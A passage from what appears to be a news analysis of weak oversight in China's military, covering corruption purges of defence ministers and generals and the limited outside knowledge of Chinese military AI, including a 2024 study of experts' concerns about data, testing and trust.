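The commission has auditors and anti-corruption inspectors, but they answer to the leaders whose programmes they examine. Journalists cannot publish an investigation like Abraham's. In July 2023 the military's equipment department publicly asked for tips about corruption in purchasing going back to 2017, about which reporters or opposition politicians might have raised the alarm years earlier. The party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption in 2024, and in early 2026 it put Zhang Youxia, the most senior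 general, under investigation. Purges on this scale, like the American dismissals of 2025, may deter people from honestly reporting bad news as well as from lying.

Outsiders know very little about how any of this affects Chinese military AI. They rely on purchasing notices, official media and articles by Chinese specialists. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of those articles for a 2024 study and found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI. Xi may receive much franker reports, but nobody outside the party's leadership can check this.
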